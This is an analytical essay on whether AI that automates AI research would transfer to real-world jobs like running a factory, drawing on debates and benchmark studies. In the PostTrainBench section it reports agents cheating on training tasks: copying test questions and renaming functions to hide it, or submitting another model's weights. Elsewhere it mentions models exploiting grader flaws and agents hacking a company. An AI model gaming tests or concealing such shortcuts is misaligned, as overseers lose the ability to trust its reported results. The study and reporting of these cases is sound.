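In a related post, *Four views of AI automation*, Paleka points out that AI companies know where their bottlenecks are and can record their own researchers and train models to do the same work. They can't do that in a factory that belongs to someone else. His argument is therefore strongest for jobs where good data and a reliable test already exist but nobody has made the effort to use them. Bookkeeping might be one. More effort would also help with plant management, but AI companies would first have to get the records.

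## The view that most skills can only be learned by practice in the world

Reed doubts that better AI researchers would make up for the missing factory records. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that for most jobs the data an AI would need doesn't exist yet, and will only be created when AI systems go out and do those jobs. He therefore denies that superintelligence could arrive quickly in a data centre that has little contact with the rest of the economy, though he doesn't think it is impossible or that the world will look normal in 50 years.

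His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have nothing suitable for their models to practise on.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't supply the examples either.
5. So AI systems will have to work throughout the economy before they can become superhuman at most of what people do in it.

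### Whether skill always takes practice

Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven today's models are. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law, and they can still lose at tic-tac-toe. He concludes that models get good at what they practise instead of accumulating one general ability. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If RL on some tasks taught models many others, Reed would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now. He acknowledges that Mechanize itself seems to expect RL to generalise more widely, but he is unconvinced.

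All of this evidence concerns trained models and today's methods, so it counts mainly against the transfer reading. We can infer little from it about a system that learns in a new way.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a similar conclusion from how AI companies spend their money. They pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if they expected their models to learn on the job soon, and that an automated AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides. But he accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the skill among all copies. The companies also need revenue, and their spending shows that they expect these skills to pay for themselves before a better learner arrives, which might take only a couple of years.

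### Writing about a task and doing it

The second step depends on Reed's distinction between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes persuasively about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Training on the advice teaches a model to produce text that looks like good advice, whether or not following it wins games. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

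Coding is the main exception, and a model that can predict code well can do much of a programmer's job. To show how much the online record of code matters, Reed imagines building today's coding models if the internet had never existed. He guesses it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI companies are in that position now for most tasks. Raising money from investors and negotiating with the Houthis, for example, have no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

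The distinction is sound, but Dominion is a poor example for Reed's larger conclusion. An AI could practise the game by playing against itself, as with chess. Claude's weakness at Dominion shows that reading isn't enough, but the practice could happen in a data centre.

Drone design is a better example. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several new drones would help Ukraine most. Nobody can write down the rules of a battlefield the way they can for a card game, so the designers need to hear from soldiers and see how prototypes fail.

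### Zero data and the new employee

Reed's third step is that even a much more efficient learning algorithm needs some data. If an algorithm becomes 1,000 times as efficient, it can learn as much from one example as it used to learn from 1,000, but it still learns nothing from zero examples. He also doubts that AI companies have improved sample efficiency much so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may have come from better data, and Davidson accepts that possibility. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a large improvement in sample efficiency is impossible.

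People seem to be a counterexample to the third step. A new plant manager who has never seen a record of how the plant runs can still be of some use on the first day. If they have managed a warehouse, for example, they already know how to read a schedule and calm an angry supplier. So if "relevant data" means data about the particular job, a learner can do something useful without any. If it means anything that helps, there is almost always some, and a more efficient learner gets more out of it.

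In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel thinks that neither a lifetime of experience nor evolution explains much of people's apparent ability to learn from little data. Counting sights and sounds as well as words would considerably narrow the gap between how much data people and models learn from, but people who are blind or deaf miss much of that information and are just as intelligent. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network the size of today's leading models, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied something like a good learning procedure.

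Patel also doubts that larger models would close the gap. In the usual formula for a language model's error, one term shrinks as the network grows and another shrinks as the data grows. An infinitely large network would eliminate only the first term. By his calculation, that would reduce the data needed about tenfold, whereas people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do.

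If Patel is right about people, a learner can start an unfamiliar job with very little data about it, so the third step is too strong. Today's models are far from able to do this.

People do still practise, though. A new manager makes mistakes for weeks while more experienced colleagues correct them. Judging by the human example, an AI would therefore need less practice, but still some. The invented trainee from earlier needed 200 shifts to learn to run a plant. An AI that learned equally well and worked all three shifts a day would need about ten weeks. Reed could be right that it would have to spend those weeks in a real plant, but the delay would be short.

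Patel is closer to this view than to Reed's. He regards robotics as a problem of algorithms more than of hardware or data, because people can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. Reed thinks the problem is missing records. If Patel is right, a better algorithm could remove much of that shortage, provided automated researchers could find one that also works outside the data centre, as Davidson expects.

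### How a laboratory could fool itself

A company without access to factories might try to simulate them. Reed's first objection is that the company would have trouble telling whether the training was working. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, the number of units a plant ships each week may be a fair sign of how well the manager runs it, but a manager whose bonus depends on that number can raise it by skipping inspections.

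In an isolated laboratory, AI researchers would aim for a test score and keep any change that raised it, including changes that exploited differences between the simulated plant and a real one. With no real plant for comparison, they might see steady progress while the model got no better at the job, a situation Reed calls a Goodhart singularity.

He supports this with SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. He reports that the people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This shows that the scores are too high, but the models can still be improving. If a model's score rises from 20% to 80%, and maintainers would reject half of the accepted solutions each time, its real success rate still rises from 10% to 40%. Real progress would stop only if the share of accepted solutions that maintainers would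 reject kept growing as the score rose. That could happen, since a more capable AI is also better at finding flaws in a grader, but one rejection rate isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Reed credits the writer Scott Alexander with the idea that real deployments would eventually replace tests. On this view, the only useful way to test whether an AI can run a restaurant is to have it try to open and run one. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes people already trying something similar with a real café and a real shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting when AI will match people at all tasks.

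A company could learn from tests in a few real cafés that its simulated ones were misleading. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to distrust a laboratory that never tests its AI on real work, but a much weaker objection to Davidson's plan, which includes tests on some real jobs.

### Information that only a market can produce

Reed's other objection to simulation would apply no matter how intelligent the simulator was. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge that people in an economy use, because it is scattered among them. Reed adds that some of it doesn't exist until people make choices. Customers may not know whether they would pay 10% more for faster delivery until they see the offer and its alternatives, in which case nobody has the answer to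 put into a simulation.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks planning each game and reading strategy threads, and by about the fifth minute the other players have made his plans useless. He expects something similar to happen to an AI that got out of a data centre after improving itself there for a year.

He is right that an AI can't work out every customer's choice in advance, but neither can the people it would compete with. A good negotiator usually doesn't know a supplier's lowest price beforehand, and much of the skill is finding it out. An AI could practise asking questions and testing offers before it met a real supplier, and it would be superhuman if it then found out more than the best human negotiator could. Similarly, someone who had played Twilight Imperium 100 times would still be surprised in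 every game, but would probably win more often than Reed does.

Hayek's point is also more relevant to some parts of a job than others. It matters more for predicting what customers will pay, which depends on their choices, than for predicting whether a bearing is about to fail. An AI company might lack data on both, but the data on bearings doesn't have to come from a market.

Herbie Bradley, who distinguished the three kinds of data shortage, warns against imagining an AI company as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can keep improving. Reed also credits him with the idea that work may change as AI takes over parts of it. For example, once AI handles routine supply contracts, the remaining negotiations may be unlike any in past records. A company would then struggle to prepare its models for the next task without first deploying them on the current one.

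This could keep AI companies collecting data indefinitely, but it wouldn't necessarily keep human managers ahead. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a related problem. Running a company successfully means having an advantage over competitors, and an AI that every competitor also uses gives none of them an advantage. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, agreed that the skill is relative but replied that people running companies without AI might still be unable to compete.

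### Learning on the job

Patel also expects deployment to matter a lot, mainly because so much of any job is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. A laboratory that employs people doesn't have to build one training process for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task. He concludes that no fixed set of skills, however large, can automate even one whole job.

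Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, replied that this is a problem of building better systems around the model. If the model could draw on enough of its user's information, it might not need to change its weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel answers by imagining a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each plays for one session and leaves notes for the next. He says no student will play well on the first try, however long the line is. The comparison fits physical skills better than office work, where good notes can save a new colleague months. Recognising macrophages is somewhere in between, since people often can't explain how they recognise a shape.

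Patel expects that once AIs can learn on the job, the copies will pool what they learn. He suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025 that this might look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even without AIs rapidly building better successors. In this scenario, deployment speeds up progress, whereas Reed mostly presents it as holding progress back.

In December 2025, Patel expected that on-the-job learning might take another five to ten years to reach human level, and that it would arrive gradually. He also expects diminishing returns, so the first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If he is right, a few thousand workplaces might supply most of what an AI needs to learn a job, far fewer than in the economy-wide deployment Reed has in mind.

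Learning from deployment would also put a company at a disadvantage if it kept its best model to itself. Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it only in June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor that released a slightly worse model earlier could gain four months of experience. This is a reason to doubt that an explosion would stay inside a data centre, if models do learn more from work for customers than from the company's own research.

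In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would invent on-the-job learning, a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. But, as with creative writing, a researcher may be able to create an ability it lacks. Evolution produced human learning without being able to reason, although it took an enormous amount of time. By June 2026, Patel was treating the question as open. He criticised both people who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research and people who assume that something godlike will result.

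### Narayanan's speed limit

Narayanan's account of self-driving cars is one example of a broader claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system that books travel, for example, also has to fail in real conditions to learn to handle unusual cases. That takes time, and people may not want the system to practise on them. In a set of slides, Narayanan says that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Wider adoption would then produce better systems, which would encourage further adoption.

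In the exchange with Cotra, he added that the consequences of errors matter, as well as the difficulty of getting data. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, partly because a shopping agent takes real actions and its mistakes can be expensive. A plant manager's mistakes can injure people, so an owner might refuse to let an AI practise, however quickly it would learn. Forethought suggests that for skills specific to one role, an AI could shadow the person doing the job, as an apprentice does. That would be safer, but the AI would see the results of that person's decisions, not its own.

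Cotra countered that training on games, code and simulations might make models better at learning in general. As an illustration, she suggested that ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. The AI in her scenario would still need some real-world data.

Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer, or a convincing simulation, would count strongly against his view. He said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and talking to a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint. But outsiders would struggle to interpret many such results because, as Cotra pointed out, they don't know what companies have trained their models on. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model could learn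 a new language from a phrasebook. Cotra was unsatisfied with a paper that had tried this, because it didn't test for real fluency.

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that this would remain true even if AI began improving itself. In principle, an AI could be superb at running factories before any factory used it. But if the AI has to learn in factories, slow adoption delays the skill as well as its effects.

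Patel does not think slow adoption explains why AI has had limited economic value so far. Skilled immigrants find work quickly, and he thinks companies would take on an AI with similar abilities even more readily than they hire people. An AI that learned as well as people do would soon have plenty of places to practise if Patel is right, but employers might take years to start using it if Narayanan is right.

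### A delay, or no beginning at all

Reed thinks current AI could help people design better drones faster, although he sometimes writes as though an AI without access to the market could make no progress at all. He doubts that a future version of Claude could design a superior drone from start to finish without advice from the front line or the chance to see prototypes fail. So an AI can have part of a skill before it practises in the world. In a data centre, an AI could similarly learn to plan shifts and check contracts, and then learn about a particular plant's machines and staff on site.

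In some fields, an AI may have little left to learn outside the data centre. Hacking is a likely example, because the practice systems and the real targets are both software. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits Reed's exception for coding, but it also means an AI wouldn't necessarily struggle in every field when it left the data centre.

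Reed also acknowledges that an AI company could get data without wide deployment by building its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be slow and expensive, and that the company would still depend on the real economy. But the possibility means his fifth step is too strong. A company might train an AI in 30 of its own plants before offering it to anyone else, and the AI's skill would seem sudden to the owners of every other plant.

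## Evidence on how far trained skills carry over

If what an AI learned on computers carried over to factories, the AI might need little time in any of those 30 plants. Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated this kind of transfer in November 2023. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI then and later co-wrote AI 2027. Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* contains the whole written conversation, which he moderated.

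Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of existing remote jobs was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

### Cotra's grizzly bear

Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to get much better at transferring skills to new tasks in the next few years. Cotra said language models had nothing like the human ability to do this, which would let a Stone Age baby brought to the present grow up to be a programmer. But she thought a company could do without that ability by training an AI directly on AI R&D. The AI would have instincts for coding, as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. It could speed up research a lot and still be slow to learn an unrelated skill such as hunting antelope. To make up for learning slowly, it could draw on everything it had read in training and write down lessons to look up later.

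Erdil thought the weaknesses would appear in research too. He expected AI to help engineers without replacing them, because it might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. Cotra gave a 15% chance that progress would be as slow as in Erdil's typical scenario, or slower, because a specialised AI could have a lot of awkward gaps in its abilities.

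Their exchange about a scenario of Kokotajlo's bears closely on whether an excellent AI researcher could do everything else. At each of the scenario's six stages, the others estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, by 2027. Erdil's estimate rose from 30% at the fourth stage to 95% at the fifth, where AI does almost all the AI research at one company. Cotra was surprised, because she didn't think an AI that could do this research by itself could necessarily do everything by itself. Erdil explained that he had pictured an AI doing practically all the work of running an AI company, and that if it did only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. So Erdil, like Newman, would infer general ability only if the job were defined broadly.

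They also discussed what would change their minds. Suppose a developer trains an AI to pick up unfamiliar video games, using only platform games, visual novels and point-and-click adventures, and the AI then plays its first shooting game decently after an hour. Erdil said this would move him substantially towards shorter timelines, and Cotra would also have moved. Kokotajlo didn't think his forecast depended on it.

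In comments under the dialogue in early 2025, Cotra wrote that the disagreements had held up well but her timelines had become substantially shorter. AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks lasting a few hours. But she had also expected that an agent would book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, and the coding came first. Erdil shortened his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, and Kokotajlo's views had barely changed.

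Kokotajlo revisited his scenario about a year later. He first judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, in which millions of people treat AI as a coworker, though he noted that models still lacked true continual learning. He then settled on somewhere between the third and fourth stages. Erdil replied that progress had been faster than his median expectation, at around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had thought possible in 2023.

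Cotra's grizzly bear prediction looks like the best so far. AI systems now lead a substantial share of the R&D work at Anthropic, though they are far worse than people at learning a new job. This supports Davidson's assumption that AI can accelerate research while it still learns slowly, and weakens Greenblatt's original argument that excellent research requires broad ability. But people still lead most of the work, and Erdil could yet be right about that part.

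### Training on one subject and testing on another

Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, which is the problem Cotra raised with tests of transfer in her exchange with Narayanan. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by taking an open model and controlling the last stage of its training themselves.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks. They also compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics hadn't made similar gains elsewhere.

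The gains from reinforcement learning are real transfer in one sense, because that stage of training included no practice in the other subjects. But the model had already read about those subjects in pretraining, so it may have learned only to use that knowledge better, for example by checking its work.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The team collected 92,000 practice problems in six areas and compared training in one area with training in another. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they practised something else, but they needed practice in the same area to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables. The researchers attribute this difference to pretraining data containing a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other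 three.

These studies show modest evidence of the wider benefits that Reed thinks nobody has shown, so he overstates his case. But the results fit his broader view fairly well, since practice carried over best to the areas that the models had already read most about. A model that had practised mathematics might reason better about what a late-delivery clause implies, because it has read thousands of contracts, but it would have much less to draw on when the supplier made a counteroffer. Both studies used questions with checkable answers and models that are small by current standards, so they don't show how far a much larger model's practice would carry over to a whole job.

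### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model it released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Without the material, the model scored 48 percentage points higher than the previous model, about five-sixths of the 57.5-point improvement it would have made with the material. The model must have got most of its hacking ability from something other than training in hacking. This is probably the clearest published evidence that a leading model can become good at something its developer tried not to teach it.

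The obvious source of this skill is programming. To break into a system, an attacker reads code, guesses where its author made a mistake, writes a small program to exploit the mistake and sees whether it works. A model that has spent much of its training finding and fixing bugs has practised nearly all of that. Material on defending systems also describes many of the weaknesses that attackers use, and a filter for cyberattack material could easily leave it in. The result therefore reflects both transfer and a heavy overlap in training data between the two fields, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

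Which explanation is right matters a lot for the factory, though it makes little difference to AI companies that want to remove a dangerous skill. If a more capable model is simply better at unfamiliar work, some of that ability should help it manage a plant, but it shouldn't help if hacking is mostly a kind of programming. The second explanation seems likelier to account for most of the result, because hacking and programming are so similar.

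The failure rate did double, from 9.5% to 19%, which suggests that training material on the skill itself still matters for the hardest part, even when a closely related skill provides the rest.

### How long a task AI can manage in each field

METR compares fields by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human professionals take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's main set consists of software and research tasks that take people one second to 16 hours. The longest horizon on these tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) revised the set in January 2026 and combined the new results with its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time stayed the same, at 196 days.

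METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in coding, mathematics and science questions were mostly around an hour or more. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, the horizon was about two minutes, though it was growing at a similar rate. Clumsy tools may explain part of the difference. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, but this isn't useful evidence about transfer because Tesla trains that system separately from the language models that do well at mathematics.

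These numbers are from July 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but the unevenness has persisted. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A gap in horizons can be converted into a delay. If two fields improve at the same rate, then:

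delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

If horizons double every seven months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is just under four years behind, and one whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter is almost six years behind. METR thought the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, which would shorten the delays to about two and three years. Nobody has measured a plant manager's work this way, and automated researchers could change the rate, so these figures aren't forecasts for factories. But they show that fields can improve at the same rate for years while one stays far behind.

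The parallel improvement is weak evidence of transfer. General gains in capability might improve performance in every field, but AI companies have also spent more each year on computing power, data and practice tasks for many fields at once, which would produce similar curves even if no skills carried over. The gaps between fields are more informative. Learning to do hour-long programming tasks doesn't enable models to do hour-long tasks in every other field, which counts against the transfer explanation, at least for the models METR tested.

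Even within software, the horizon depends on how clearly someone has specified the task. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, described an extreme case on its podcast. His benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an AI to rebuild a program without seeing its code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times. AI systems have rebuilt one program whose original version has about 16,000 lines, a job that Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. He thinks the precise specification helps because the AI can keep working and always check how close it is to finishing.

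A plant manager has no working copy of a well-run plant to compare with. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon means an AI can do roughly what a new hire or remote contractor could do in eight hours, which is less than someone who knows the workplace could. An AI could therefore have a long horizon on software and still struggle in a plant for reasons that have little to do with machinery.

### Why test scores rise together

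Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians can measure the strength of this tendency by finding a general factor, the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this for dozens of open language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across a set of standard tests. The next two factors seemed to reflect separate strengths in reasoning and programming.

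This seems to support Greenblatt. If one number describes most of what a model can do, an AI with superb research scores should rate highly on that number and be good at nearly everything. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, ran a similar analysis on more recent models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and also found a large general factor. The next largest component distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

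The main problem with reading this as transfer, which Burnham raised, is that developers may be working on all the benchmarks at once. Suppose one company spends $10 million each on bookkeeping data and coding data, and another spends $1 million on each. The first company's model will probably be better at both, so a general factor will appear in the scores even if practice at coding does nothing for bookkeeping. A company's budget or the size of its model can therefore produce the same pattern as general intelligence.

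The early open models are an especially clear example because they differed mainly in size and in how much broad internet text they were trained on, so one number should describe them well. We would expect this from Paleka's account of AI's history. The different mix of strengths in Anthropic's models also suggests that a company's choices about what to train for now show up in the scores.

A general factor also describes only the kinds of tests that went into it. On the podcast, Burnham responded to the complaint that models that do well on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, still can't do all of a scientist's work. He said those models were surely also good at other questions like those. The general factor likewise gives us good reason to expect a model with high scores to do well on the next written exam. But no benchmark in these analyses involved running a factory or bargaining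 with a supplier, so we can't infer from the factor whether those skills would rise too.

### What models still miss in pictures

Greenblatt excluded vision from the skills that a superhuman AI researcher would need, and recent tests suggest this was sensible. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a group counted only if the model answered each of its four variants correctly four times.

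Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge put the visual share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. The researchers also designed the questions to make models fail, and kept only those that at least one model had failed, so the 73% doesn't show how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

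The differences between models are harder to explain away. This table gives the share of groups that each model got completely right, under the strict rule of four tries at every variant:

| Model | Mathematics and symbol manipulation | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
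| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are about equally good at the symbolic questions, but their vision scores are 26 points apart. Reliability with symbols evidently doesn't carry over to pictures.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how long the models could reason. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its symbolic score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Models learned to reason at length largely by practising mathematics and code, so this is fairly direct evidence that one of the main benefits of that practice doesn't carry over to vision. Thinking longer about how many keys are in a bunch won't help much if the model hasn't noticed that one key is partly hidden behind another.

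This counts against the transfer reading, but it gives Reed less support than one might expect. The internet is full of pictures, so a lack of recorded data isn't the obvious cause. The models may lose detail when they convert a picture into numbers, which would be a design flaw that AI researchers could fix without collecting data in factories. The jump from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 also shows that vision can improve quickly, though outsiders can't tell how much of that jump came from more visual training and how much from a better model overall.

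Results from other vision tests conflict on how deep the problem is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that require an intuitive grasp of a scene. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, and 41% came from failing to infer something the picture doesn't directly show. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared weakness.

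By contrast, *HumanVQA* (2026) found few failures shared by most models. At least 85% of people answered 518 of its visual questions correctly, and only two of those questions were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models. All eleven answered about half of them correctly. The difference probably comes from how researchers chose the questions. A benchmark built from questions that models get wrong will contain shared weaknesses, while on everyday pictures, most questions that one good model gets wrong can be answered by another.

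Skills don't always rise together within vision either. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. In one group of four spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, all with the same logic, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three for 11 combined. A skill that doesn't reliably carry over to a near copy of the same question is a poor basis for predicting what a model would do on a factory floor, even if the model succeeds on most tries.

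Unlike the models, people did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and mathematics. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, explain this kind of reversal by evolution. They argue that seeing and walking are not simple tasks, but people find them easy because their ancestors' survival depended on them. A research job that consists of text and code may therefore not require the abilities that people take for granted in a plant manager.

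Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that no system can be good at everything. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. The theorem is weak support for their claim, because the jobs in an economy are a tiny, closely related subset of all possible problems, and one method could well suit most of them. Their more useful proposal is to judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, since any list of what it can already do will be incomplete. By that standard, a trained model's poor transfer to new tasks would matter much less if its learning algorithm could learn factory work in a few weeks.

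## Evidence on AI systems training models, and on how little data they need

An AI that excels at AI research but knows nothing about factories might still be able to train a model to run one. Several research groups have measured how well AI systems train models. Others have measured how quickly models learn unfamiliar tasks, which affects how much data the training would take.

### Ten hours to train a small model

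*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly directly whether AI agents can train a model to do better at a given task. Each agent had ten hours and one H100, a chip widely used for training AI, to raise a small base model's score on a test. It could search the web for data and choose any training method, but it got no starter code, and the rules forbade training on the test questions or substituting another model. The study used four base models and seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests covered mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program).

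In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had tuned. The agent's gain was less impressive than it looks, because the untrained models scored 18.1% when they were first shown a few worked examples. Many of their wrong answers were wrong only in their format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

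Agents have since passed that level. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a version of the benchmark that its makers revised in July to prevent cheating. In the paper's own runs, which used a weaker chip but gave agents extra guidance and pre-downloaded data, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%. That score closes about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, compared with about a third for Opus 4.6.

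Comparing the agents with the developers is unfair to both. The developers used teams of experts and thousands of hours of chip time, but they needed a model that was good at many things, whereas each agent trained its model for a single test. Agents have therefore beaten the developers on some narrow targets. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's tuned version scored 67%.

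How well an agent trains a model depends a lot on the skill being taught. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol trained SmolLM3-3B, one of the paper's four base models, to 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version. On creative writing, the agent's version reached only 13.6%, compared with 49.2% for the official one.

Function calling is easy to train for because a program can check each call exactly. Gao and colleagues found that large gains in creative writing often came from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distilled from a larger model in ten runs, six of them on creative writing or health advice. The rules allow this, but it only works if some model already has the skill, so an automated researcher couldn't use it to make the first good AI plant manager.

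Some agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues had an AI judge inspect the agents' code and data, and it flagged 23 cases among five recently added agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one, it copied test questions into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up after several failed attempts and submitted the developer's own tuned model. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating the judge caught didn't raise the averages. A similar agent training a plant manager in a simulation might look for flaws in the simulation, which is part of Reed's worry about isolated laboratories optimising the wrong measure.

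### Training a model to train models

Gao and colleagues also showed that skill at training models is fairly easy to train. They built an automatic system that turned datasets from research papers into 281 practice tasks, then had leading models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the model it was training improved. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the same set-up.

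A few hundred good demonstrations were enough to make a mid-sized model competitive with much larger ones, but the fine-tuned model remained weak in two areas that the demonstrations covered poorly. Attempts to train for hard competition mathematics had rarely succeeded, so few of them passed the filter. None of the sessions showed distillation, which produces large gains in creative writing, so the model didn't learn it. These gaps arose within AI research itself, where data is unusually easy to collect. Gao and colleagues haven't yet used their fine-tuned model to train its own successor.

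Noeri, a company that specialises open models for customers, uses an AI to improve models for professional work, along with their training data and the software around them. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that the resulting system fully completed 40.5% of the tasks on a legal benchmark, compared with 18.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, at about a seventh of the cost per task. Noeri reports that the gains hold on tasks the system had never seen.

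Legal work is much closer to negotiating a supply contract than competition mathematics is, so this result is good evidence for the training reading. It shows that an automated process can produce a specialist that beats a leading general model. However, the process had a benchmark to improve on, and reviewing a contract is easier to grade than bargaining with a supplier. Some of the gain may also have come from better software around the model rather than a newly trained skill.

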